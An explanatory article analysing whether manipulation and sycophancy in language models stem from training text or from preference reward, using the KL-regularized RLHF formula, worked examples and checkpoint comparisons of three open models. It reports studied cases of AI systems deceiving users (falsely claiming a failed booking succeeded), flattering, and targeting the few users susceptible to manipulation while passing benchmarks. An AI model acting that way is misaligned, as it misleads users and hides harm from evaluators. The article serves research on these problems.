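# Experimental designs that separate data and reward contributions to manipulative model behavior

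## What does it mean to blame manipulation on data or on reward?

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then adjust it further according to judgments of its answers. Some of the resulting models flatter, mislead or pressure users, although nobody asked them to. The cause may be the training text, which contains many examples of people doing these things to one another. It may also be the reward, the score that training pushes the model to raise, since a flattering answer can score higher than an honest one. The two may also act together. Researchers try to separate these causes by varying one while holding the other fixed.

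### Manipulation and its relatives

Manipulation is influence over a person's beliefs, feelings or choices by means that bypass or exploit their judgment. Philosophers disagree about the exact boundaries. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sorted the competing definitions by four criteria:

- **Incentive.** The behavior raises the reward, or lowers the error score, that the system receives in training.
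- **Intent.** One can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective.
- **Covertness.** The person is to some degree unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** On one account that the paper reviews, the person would have been better off without the influence.

Carroll and colleagues regard covertness as a likely prerequisite for manipulation but see problems with harm, intent and incentive as criteria. Harm depends on contested values. For example, making organ donation the default raises registrations by exploiting inertia, and many people approve of it. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in a language model. An incentive can exist without the system acting on it, and a randomly initialized system could in principle behave manipulatively by chance. Studies of what causes manipulation have another reason to leave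 incentive out of the definition. If behavior counted as manipulation only where a reward favored it, the definition would already assume the link to reward that the studies are meant to test.

There is also a more basic objection to defining manipulation by intent. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that language models have no interests or social aims, so words like "sycophant" wrongly imply a motive. This seems right as a warning about vocabulary, but it doesn't rule out defining manipulation by its means. One can ask whether a message works by bypassing a person's judgment without assuming that the model wants to do so. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Alignment of Language Agents*, leaving intent out of their definitions of both deception and manipulation. They did require that the person's response benefit the system, in the sense of lower error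 or higher reward, to distinguish systematic manipulation from mere mistakes.

Manipulation is close to several other kinds of influence. One is rational persuasion, which gives a person relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to weigh these. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give the example of a fitness coach, who persuades rationally by citing proven health benefits and manipulates by shaming a client's body. The coach may do both in one conversation, so El-Sayed and colleagues think the two are hard to separate in practice.

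Deception is manipulation that works through a false belief. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024), a model learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking tool had failed. Manipulation can also rely only on true statements, as when someone tries to keep a friend off a plane by talking about recent crashes that really happened.

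Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user regardless of accuracy. A typical case is a model that answers a medical question correctly, hears "I don't think that's right", and switches to a wrong answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) requires a cue from the user, a shift by the model toward that cue, and a resulting loss of accuracy or independent judgment, so accepting a valid correction does not count. In the typical case the model adopts the user's view, whereas manipulation changes what the user thinks or does. Flattery can be both, since praise can make a person less critical. Because it can do this without outright lies, *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) treats flattery as related to deception but distinct from it.

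The dispute over data and reward is about how often a model uses manipulative cues, rather than how far people change their beliefs or actions in response. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both in studies with 10,101 participants and found that the frequency of cues did not consistently predict how far people changed.

### What happens at each stage of training

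*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard training sequence of at least three stages, to which some developers add a fourth. The training text changes at every stage, but the objective changes only at some.

**Pretraining** uses a very large and mostly unsorted corpus, much of it from the web. The program reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts it to make the actual next token more probable. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity to minimize is

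$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

This formula has no term for the reader or for whether the text is true or kind. A swindler's letter counts as much as a recipe of the same length, and to predict the letter well, a model must learn something about how swindlers write. This stage produces a base model, which continues documents and has no settled habit of answering questions.

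**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** turns the base model into something like an assistant. Developers collect prompts with example responses, written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce the responses. This uses the same formula as the base model's training, applied to different text. If many example responses open by praising the question, the model learns to open that way too.

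In **preference tuning**, people or other models judge which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments to train a reward model, which scores responses. The language model then writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Preference tuning is the first stage where the training objective depends on someone's approval. The training text also changes at this stage, so comparing the model before and after preference tuning isn't enough to tell whether the new objective or the new text mattered.

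The fourth stage is **reinforcement learning with checkable rewards**. The model works on problems in fields such as mathematics or programming, and an automatic check tests whether the answer is right. Flattery does not affect the result. The stage might still change how a model treats people, but only as a side effect.

### The two hypotheses

According to the content hypothesis, a model manipulates mainly because its training text contains manipulation to imitate. In the strongest form of this argument, a model learns to produce manipulation by learning to predict human writing, which contains many seductions, sales pitches, family quarrels and pieces of propaganda. It then manipulates when it is in a situation that resembles one in the text. On this view, later training can change how often the model manipulates but does not create the behavior. Carroll and colleagues call imitation of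 internet data the simplest way manipulation could arise in language models, and they mention novels as a source.

A variant of the argument concerns text about AI itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on many accounts of scheming machines makes it more likely to act like them when a prompt identifies it as an AI assistant.

According to the objective hypothesis, a model manipulates mainly because manipulation earned reward in training. The strongest form of this hypothesis starts from the fact that whoever gives the feedback is fallible. Raters cannot check everything, and they tend to like agreement. Users may click "thumbs up" long before the bad consequences of a piece of advice arrive. When the response that wins approval differs from the one that honestly helps, training for approval favors the first. The model can find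 such responses by trial and error even if no training text demonstrated them. Kenton and colleagues describe one version of this as feedback tampering, in which the system manipulates a person into giving it more positive feedback. They also cite a summarization system that scored high with its reward model and low with human evaluators. This example shows the same gap between a score and what it was meant to measure, though it does not involve manipulation.

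Both papers thus recognize that manipulation can come from the data or from the training process. Kenton and colleagues separate mistakes in the data from mistakes in the design of the training process, but they count a badly chosen reward as a data mistake. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, though they give no measurement to support this. A year later, Williams and colleagues wrote that it was still somewhat unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining data.

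The disagreement is over whether data or reward is the main cause of manipulation. Hardly anyone denies that both can contribute, and a simple formula can express how a behavior's prior frequency and its reward combine. But the two hypotheses predict different results in particular experiments.

| Experiment | Expected if content is the main cause | Expected if the objective is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
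| Test the base model | It already manipulates when the prompt gives occasion | It rarely does; the behavior grows with preference tuning |
| Remove manipulative text, keep the reward | Manipulation falls and stays low | Manipulation returns as reward training proceeds |
| Change the reward, keep the starting model | Little changes | Manipulation rises and falls with what the reward favors |
| Trace the behavior to training examples | The influential examples depict manipulation | The influential examples are responses that raters liked |
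| Prompt for different personas | The behavior varies strongly with the character | Much of it persists across characters |
| See whom the model manipulates | People in situations like those in the text | People whose feedback counts, above all those easily won over |

The first two rows have attracted the most attention, but each is harder to interpret than it looks. A base model holds a conversation only if a researcher sets up the text to look like one, so the result depends on the setup. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, review earlier measurements, some of which found base models more sycophantic than the assistants built from them, and others less.

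Filtering has a different weakness. Suppose a developer removes manipulative text and the model then manipulates less, even after preference tuning. This doesn't show that the data alone caused the manipulation. Reward training can only strengthen behavior the model at least occasionally produces, and filtering may have made manipulation too rare to be reinforced. In that case, both the data and the reward were necessary. The result is also ambiguous if filtering doesn't reduce manipulation, because the example responses in SFT may have reintroduced it.

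### Why the answer matters

If the content of the training data causes manipulation, some valuable text is also hazardous. A developer who wants a model to be good at negotiation, counseling or ethical argument will look for writing on persuasion, philosophy and social skill, and the same writing explains how to get people to act against their own judgment. Filtering would help, but Carroll and colleagues point out that manipulation in text can be too subtle to filter easily. A model trained without examples of manipulation may also be worse at recognizing it.

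On this view, adding data can be a remedy as well as deleting it. Tice and colleagues gave their models scenarios with two possible actions, one acceptable and one misaligned, meaning that it conflicts with what the model's developers want. A model with ordinary pretraining data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time on their main set of questions. Filtering out text about AI reduced this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. These figures were measured before SFT and preference tuning, which made the differences smaller but did not erase them. They also cover misaligned choices in general, of which manipulation is a small part.

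If the reward is the cause, the behavior could return even after a developer cleans the corpus, and the feedback would have to change instead. Kenton and colleagues suggest that someone outside the conversation could evaluate the response, so that the person the model has influenced does not also grade it. Williams and colleagues see a related advantage in paid raters over ordinary users, because a model usually has no information about the individual rater and so cannot tailor its approach to that person's weaknesses.

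The diagnosis also affects who is held responsible. Yang and colleagues observe that sycophancy is usually explained by human preferences, which tends to place its source with users. They argue that if the behavior comes mostly from pretraining and SFT, developers' decisions about training data deserve more of the blame, and measures aimed only at preference tuning may not be enough.

### Why sycophancy is an imperfect stand-in

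Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy, largely because it is easy to measure. A researcher asks questions with known answers, objects to the model's replies, and counts how often the model changes its answer. Detecting manipulation is harder because it requires judging whether a message bypassed someone's reasoning, and existing tests agree poorly with one another.

Even within sycophancy, results for one behavior may not carry over to another. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, found that researchers use the term for anything from agreeing with a false claim to withholding criticism. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats agreement with false claims and direct praise as separate behaviors. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, examined three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier given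 only the text of the replies could barely distinguish the modes, at 57.8% accuracy, while the model's internal activity separated them perfectly from layer 14 onward, suggesting that similar replies can come from different processes.

Different forms of sycophancy may also come from different stages of training. Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested deferred to claims placed in the prompt. They also found that dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every model with further training. If the two forms can have different origins, a result about either is weak evidence about deception or emotional pressure.

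A sycophancy score that stays flat after preference tuning does not rule out that the reward taught the model to manipulate a few people. The most direct evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who trained models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful encouragement. Scores on standard sycophancy benchmarks often did not change, even for models that had learned to manipulate. In a simulated therapy chat where only 2% of users were open to such manipulation, the model learned to single them out and treated everyone else properly, and its benchmark scores matched those from before training. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the scores but left the harmful behavior in the therapy chats largely in place.

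## Can the two contributions be separated if they interact?

Reward training starts from a model that already gives some answers more often than others, so how much a reward increases manipulation depends on how often the model manipulated beforehand. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this dependence for an idealized form of preference tuning. The result can be used to show when the effects of data and reward are additive, and why they usually aren't.

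### How a reward changes the frequency of a behavior

Developers rarely let a model pursue reward without limit. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. For a prompt $x$, training then looks for the distribution $\pi$ over responses $y$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution is from the old one. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so the reward has more influence on the trained model. Shapira and colleagues call $\pi_0$ the base policy, but it has usually been through SFT already. Its behavior then comes from both the example responses and the pretraining text, and the formula does not separate their contributions.

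The best distribution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

The solution multiplies each response's original probability by the exponential of its scaled reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, if one response scores one point above another, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of about 2.7. This solution is optimal because the objective equals a constant minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The solution is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) relates it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from the 2000s.

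Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues gives the resulting change in any behavior. Let $g(x,y)$ be a score for the behavior, for example 1 for a manipulative response and 0 for any other. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right).$$

The covariance is positive if manipulative responses tend to get more weight from the reward than other responses. It is computed over the starting model's responses, so it depends on both that model and the reward. When $\beta$ is small, the change is roughly $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, r)$, and manipulation increases if manipulative responses score higher on average.

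For a behavior that a response either shows or doesn't, the theorem becomes more concrete. Let $p$ be the base rate, $m_1$ the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's manipulative responses, and $m_0$ the same average among its other responses. Corollary 2 puts the change at

$$p^* - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the behavior is almost absent, which leaves reward little to amplify, or almost universal, which leaves little room for an increase. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. It hardly ever endorses a false claim, so a reward for agreement barely changes its behavior.

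The proof also implies a version in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{m_1}{m_0} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose the multiplier $m_1/m_0$ is 9, as in an example from *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) where a rate of 10% rises to 50% and a rate of 50% rises to 90%. The same reward would raise a rate of 0.01% to only 0.09%, and a rate of 98% to 99.8%. The gain is largest at a base rate of 25%, which rises to 75%.

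A low base rate protects a model only against a reward of limited strength. Raising a rate from 0.01% to 50% takes a multiplier of about 10,000, but the multiplier grows exponentially with $\beta$. If all manipulative responses earn one score and all others a lower one, a multiplier of 10,000 needs a $\beta$ only about 4.2 times as large as a multiplier of 9 does.

Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward's bias toward agreeing responses to the people who compare responses. Their Theorem 4 assumes that each response has a hidden score and that raters' choices depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. Under this assumption, the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average exactly when the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one is positive. Theorem 5 extends this to raters who do not fit the assumption, as long as the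 bias is large enough compared with the reward model's error.

This condition is stricter than requiring that raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 85% of agreeing responses win 70% of their comparisons with corrections, and the other 15% are so bad that they win only 0.5%. Agreement wins about 60% of comparisons overall, yet its average reward is lower than that of corrections. Counting how often raters preferred the sycophantic answer is therefore not enough to determine whether the reward encourages or discourages sycophancy.

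### A worked example with two corpora

Suppose a developer has two corpora, one containing much more manipulation than the other. A model trained on the corpus with less manipulation manipulates in 2% of its responses to some prompt, and a model trained on the other does so in 20%. The developer then applies a reward that multiplies the odds of manipulation by 9.

| Corpus | Without the reward | With the reward |
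|---|---|---|
| Little manipulative text | 2% | 15.5% |
| Much manipulative text | 20% | 69.2% |

The rate is 67.2 percentage points higher in the model with both causes than in the model with neither. How many of these points are due to data?

Changing the corpus first raises the rate from 2% to 20%, so data accounts for 18.0 points. Adding the reward then raises the rate to 69.2%, so the reward accounts for 49.2. If the reward is applied first, it raises the rate from 2% to 15.5% and accounts for only 13.5 points, while the corpus accounts for the remaining 53.7. Data's share of the increase is therefore 27% when the corpus is changed first and 80% when the reward is applied first. Better measurement wouldn't resolve this difference, because both calculations use the same four rates.

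The ambiguity comes from the interaction. The reward raises the rate by 13.5 points with the cleaner corpus and 49.2 with the other, and the difference of 35.7 points belongs to neither cause alone. A common compromise is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each cause's contribution over the possible orders of adding the causes. This attributes 35.9 points to data and 31.4 to reward. It treats the causes evenly by splitting the interaction in half, but the result doesn't predict what any intervention would do. Starting from the model with both causes, switching to the cleaner corpus lowers the rate by 53.7 points, and dropping the reward lowers it by 49.2. These reductions add up to more than the whole increase because either step also removes the interaction.

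The interaction disappears if one measures the behavior by the logarithm of its odds. The four log-odds are −3.89 and −1.39 without the reward, and −1.69 and 0.81 with it. Changing the corpus adds 2.51 with or without the reward, and the reward adds 2.20 with either corpus. Each change multiplies the odds by a fixed number, which adds that number's logarithm to the log-odds. In Bayes' rule, evidence likewise multiplies the prior odds. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the whole training objective this way, treating the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

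Data accounts for 53% of the increase on the log-odds scale. The averaged points also give 53%, but the match is close to a coincidence. If the reward multiplied the odds by 1,000, data's share would be 27% on the log-odds scale and 11% using the averaged points.

Log-odds are the better default for studying causes, because a change in the base rate alone does not change the estimated effect of the reward. They are less useful for judging harm, which depends on how many manipulative responses people receive. The same addition of 2.20 in log-odds means about 135 more of these responses per thousand with one corpus and 492 more with the other.

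### When the log-odds are not additive either

The clean result depends on several assumptions that an experiment can easily violate, including that all manipulative responses to the prompt earn the same reward and all other responses earn the same reward as each other. Without this assumption, $m_1$ and $m_0$ depend on the kind of manipulation each corpus taught. Suppose the reward gives clumsy flattery half the weight of an honest answer and skilled flattery nine times the weight. A model that flatters clumsily in 2% of responses will drop to about 1%, while a model that flatters skillfully in 20% will rise to 69.2%. Because the same reward reduces manipulation in one model and increases it in the other, no change of scale can separate the two contributions.

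Unequal rewards can also reverse the effect as optimization gets stronger. Shapira and colleagues show this with a case where every sycophantic response scores 1, while honest responses mostly score 0 and occasionally much more. If one honest response in a hundred scores 5 and the rest score 0, the odds of sycophancy rise by about half at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 2$, the rare high-scoring answers dominate, and the odds fall to about a thirtieth of their original value. Two laboratories using the same data and reward could therefore disagree about whether the reward causes sycophancy, only because one optimized harder.

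The example also assumes the same reward for both corpora. If the developer builds a new reward model for each corpus, the multipliers may differ, and part of the apparent effect of the reward is then an effect of the data. Keeping the scoring rule fixed may not be enough either, because the training prompts also determine which behavior earns points. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each prompt included a suggested answer from a user. They rewarded only correct answers, not agreement with the user, and varied how often the suggestion was right from 10% to 90%. When it was right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test, presumably because following the user had been an easier way to be correct than doing the arithmetic.

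The formula applies to one prompt at a time, but studies usually report averages over many prompts. Applying it to an average also assumes that every prompt has the same base rate. If a model manipulates 2% of the time on every prompt, a multiplier of 9 raises the average to 15.5%. If it always manipulates on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, the same multiplier changes nothing. The same reward could therefore have quite different effects on models trained on two corpora, even if their average base rates are equal, so an experiment should record the rate for each prompt.

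Finally, additivity depends on how developers use the reward. Instead of training the model, they can use best-of-N, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Theorem 3 of Shapira and colleagues gives a similar covariance for this method, based on each response's rank among the model's responses. Suppose every manipulative response outscores every honest one, and the developer keeps the best of 16. The outcome is manipulative whenever at least one of the 16 is, so a manipulation rate of 2% rises to 27.6%, and a rate of 20% rises to 97.2%. The odds increase by a factor of about 19 in the first case and 138 in the second. The interaction therefore remains on the log-odds scale, even though the reward is the same and every response falls into one of two classes.

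### Necessary, sufficient and amplifying causes

Much of the dispute over shares goes away when researchers ask more specific questions, which don't require dividing up the 67.2 points. They can ask whether manipulation would occur without the content, or without the reward. In the worked example, it would occur in both cases: the model trained on the cleaner corpus still reaches 15.5% once the reward is added, and the rate without the reward is 20%. They can also ask how much each cause changes the rate while the other is present, which is 53.7 points for the corpus and 49.2 for the reward.

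A cause can be necessary, sufficient or amplifying. It is necessary if the behavior does not occur without it. It is sufficient if the behavior occurs whenever it is present, with or without the other cause. It is amplifying if the behavior would occur anyway but the cause makes it more frequent. Since hardly any model has a rate of exactly zero, "occurs" has to mean that the rate exceeds some threshold, and the choice of threshold can change how a cause is classified. The following table applies different thresholds to the same four models.

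| Rate that counts as manipulative | Manipulative content | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | Amplifying only | Amplifying only |
| Above 10% | Sufficient, not necessary | Sufficient, not necessary |
| Above 18% | Necessary and sufficient | Amplifying only |
| Above 50% | Necessary, not sufficient | Necessary, not sufficient |

A supporter of the content hypothesis could choose a threshold of 18% and claim that the results fully support it. With a threshold of 50%, both causes are necessary and neither is sufficient. A researcher should therefore fix the threshold before seeing the results, or report all four rates and let readers apply their own threshold. Measuring all four rates requires the crossed design, which trains a model for every combination of corpus and reward.

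"Without the reward" is itself ambiguous. It can mean skipping preference tuning, but this also changes the model's helpfulness, style and length of answers. It can also mean keeping the reward and removing only its tilt toward the behavior. Theorem 6 of Shapira and colleagues describes how to do this for sycophancy. Among all models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, they look for the one closest to the normally tuned model. Training produces it if one subtracts a penalty from the reward of each sycophantic response:

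$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the example, $\beta\lambda$ equals $\ln 9$, or 2.20, which is exactly the amount the reward added to the log-odds. The penalty would bring the two models back to 2% and 20%, while the reward would still favor better answers over worse ones within each class. Using the penalty therefore gives a cleaner comparison than leaving out preference tuning. However, it requires an automatic detector of the behavior, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector risks teaching the model to exploit its errors. This is a serious obstacle for manipulation, which existing tests identify less reliably than sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues proved the theorem but left testing the correction to future work, and their experiments concern the direction in which existing reward models push behavior.

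### Where the formula stops describing real training

Shapira and colleagues state that their analysis assumes unlimited preference data and a training process that reaches the exact optimum. Real training stops earlier, and it adjusts a network rather than a list of probabilities. These differences have opposite effects, so it isn't obvious whether the formula overstates or understates what reward can do.

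The formula multiplies probabilities, so a response that starts at zero probability stays there. In a toy model with a fixed list of responses, Soubki and colleagues likewise found that a trait no response displays can neither rise nor fall. But as Wu and colleagues point out, a language model normally gives every possible sequence of tokens some positive probability. Even a model trained on a corpus free of manipulation could therefore become manipulative under some rewards. In practice, the risk depends on how rare the response is, and testing can only put an upper limit on its rate. If 8,192 samples contain no instance of a behavior, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 0.037%. A multiplier of 9 would raise that rate to no more than 0.33%, but a multiplier of 3,000 could raise it above 50%.

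Rarity is a bigger obstacle in training than in the formula, because training can reinforce only the responses it samples. If training samples eight responses per prompt and the model manipulates 20% of the time, 83% of these groups contain a manipulative response. At 2%, only 15% do, and at 0.01%, fewer than one in a thousand. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved a related result for a simplified model with one correct response per prompt. The number of scored responses needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the starting probability of the correct response. When the starting model is barely better than chance, that number can grow exponentially with response length. Giving feedback after each token, instead of only at the end, avoids this exponential growth. So if training stops early, a low base rate limits manipulation more than the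 formula implies, and data and reward interact even on the log-odds scale.

Generalization has the opposite effect. All of a network's responses share the same parameters, so reinforcing one also changes the probability of others, including some that training has never sampled, and these may be sampled in later rounds. Repeating the idealized update, by contrast, is equivalent to making one larger update, since multiplying the odds by 9 twice multiplies them by 81.

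Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, observed this in puzzles where a model has to reduce a string of letters to a single target letter. They pretrained the model on individual rewriting steps, then rewarded it only for well-formed output that ended in the right letter. The hardest puzzles were too long to solve one step at a time within the output limit. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 puzzles at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve puzzles at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several steps into one, which its pretraining data never showed.

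The same study changed the pretraining data while keeping the reward fixed. When the data rarely showed several shortening steps in a row, the model never reliably learned to merge them. Abdulsalam and colleagues then tried data with more shortening steps overall but still few in a row, which helped little. The arrangement of the relevant examples mattered more than their number. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites similar evidence that the same post-training objective leads to different outcomes after different pretraining.

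The base rate can miss part of what data contributes, because two models can both have a rate near zero for the finished behavior while only one has the parts from which reward can build it. A corpus might contain no complete example of someone isolating a victim from their friends, but many examples of sympathy, praise and doubts about other people's motives. Whether reward training would combine these into manipulation is unknown. The evidence that reward can combine parts comes from puzzles, and from a follow-up with logic circuits in a larger model, where an automatic check could recognize every success.

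Evidence also suggests that such construction is uncommon. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other questions, with up to thousands of attempts per question. After training, one model solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had. Losses exceeded gains in every comparison that they totaled across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning mostly made existing successes more reliable. Manipulation may well follow the same pattern, which would make the formula a reasonable first approximation.

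*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes eliciting a behavior, which makes an already accessible response more reliable, from creating one, which brings a previously unreachable response within reach. If reward only elicits manipulation, the data that makes manipulation accessible is a necessary cause, and removing enough of that data should prevent it. If reward can create manipulation from harmless parts, removing complete examples of manipulation from the data may only delay it.

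## At which training stage does the behavior appear?

To apply the odds formula to a real model, a researcher needs the rate of the behavior before and after the reward. Some developers publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from the end of each training stage, so outsiders can measure both rates. They run the same test on the base, SFT, preference-tuned and final checkpoints, and attribute each change in the score to the stage between two checkpoints. If a model flatters in 20% of its answers after SFT and 50% after preference tuning, they attribute the increase of 30 percentage points to preference tuning. The comparison uses real training runs, but the researcher can't control what the developer changed within a stage.

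Most papers have attributed sycophancy to preference tuning. The standard reference is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). According to Yang and colleagues' summary, it found that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants and that people and reward models often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. Preference tuning could therefore plausibly increase sycophancy, but these findings don't show how sycophantic the models were before that stage. Yang and colleagues point out that later papers repeated the explanation without comparing models with earlier training stages.

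### Three open models, three tests

Yang and colleagues compared the checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, where the last number is the model's size in billions of parameters. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 use DPO for preference tuning, followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. SmolLM3 uses a relative of DPO called APO. The comparison used three tests:

- **SycEval** has 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions. When the model answers correctly, a simulated user insists on a wrong answer, sometimes claiming expertise or citing an invented paper. The score is the share of these challenges that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.
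- **Perez**, named after the lead author of the paper that introduced it, has users who describe themselves and their opinions, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of clear answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- **ELEPHANT** asks for personal advice and measures whether the model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The score averages four such rates.

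| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
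| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned one. Preference tuning raised the score in four comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of these increases were in OLMo 3. It lowered the score in four others, so the average change over all nine was 0.3 points. SFT added 27 to 35 points on ELEPHANT. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining and SFT, and that preference tuning plays a secondary role.

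These results are good evidence against the claim that sycophancy first appears in preference tuning. They are weaker evidence about the effect of human approval, because humans supplied few of the judgments. According to Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, a GPT model judged the responses for Tülu 3 and about half of the pairs for OLMo 3. For most of the other OLMo 3 pairs, the developers simply treated a large model's response as better than a small model's. Sharma and colleagues' explanation concerns human raters and reward models that learn from them, and none of these three pipelines tests it directly.

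The largest rise after SFT is also hard to explain by approval. On the Perez test, OLMo 3 gained 11.7 points during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, more than it gained from SFT and DPO together. Yang and colleagues don't identify a cause. OLMo 3 may have learned to follow the user's suggestions because these were often correct, a side effect that Soubki and colleagues produced in another model with arithmetic problems. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points in the corresponding stage.

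### Testing the 92% figure

A ratio of two sycophancy scores is meaningful only if zero means no sycophancy, but a neutral model scores 50% on the Perez test. If preference tuning raised a neutral model's score from 50% to 54%, it would have caused all of the model's sycophancy, yet the SFT checkpoint would still have 93% of the preference-tuned score.

Tülu 3 shows how much this matters. Its Perez scores at the first three checkpoints are 72.1, 84.8 and 92.0, and 84.8 is indeed 92% of 92.0. But the model gained 19.9 points between the base and preference-tuned checkpoints, and DPO supplied 7.2 of them, or 36%. On the log-odds scale, where the same reward has the same effect whatever the base rate, SFT added 0.77 and DPO added 0.72. The two stages then look almost equally important. (This treats the average as if it were the rate on a single prompt, so it is only a rough check.)

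The average also combines three sets of questions with different results. In Tülu 3, SFT accounted for most of the change on politics and on natural language processing research. On philosophy, the rate was 75.9% in the base model, 77.2% after SFT and 90.4% after DPO, so DPO accounted for 13.2 of the 14.5 points. The claim that preference tuning is secondary is therefore false for philosophy in this model.

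The correction doesn't always favor preference tuning. In OLMo 3, DPO contributed only 2.2 of the 10.2 points gained on the Perez test by the end of the DPO stage, and in SmolLM3 it contributed none.

The ELEPHANT score depends on which rates are averaged. It omits how often models avoid giving direct guidance to people who were in the wrong, which Yang and colleagues measured with Reddit posts whose readers had ruled against the poster. During DPO this rate rose from 65.8% to 83.9% in OLMo 3 and from 67.2% to 82.8% in Tülu 3. The score also omits two measures of accepting the user's premise, on which OLMo 3 improved substantially. Averaging all seven rates turns Tülu 3's 0.8-point decrease during DPO into a 1.5-point increase, so preference tuning raises five of the nine scores instead of four. The changes are still small, but the count of four is not very robust.

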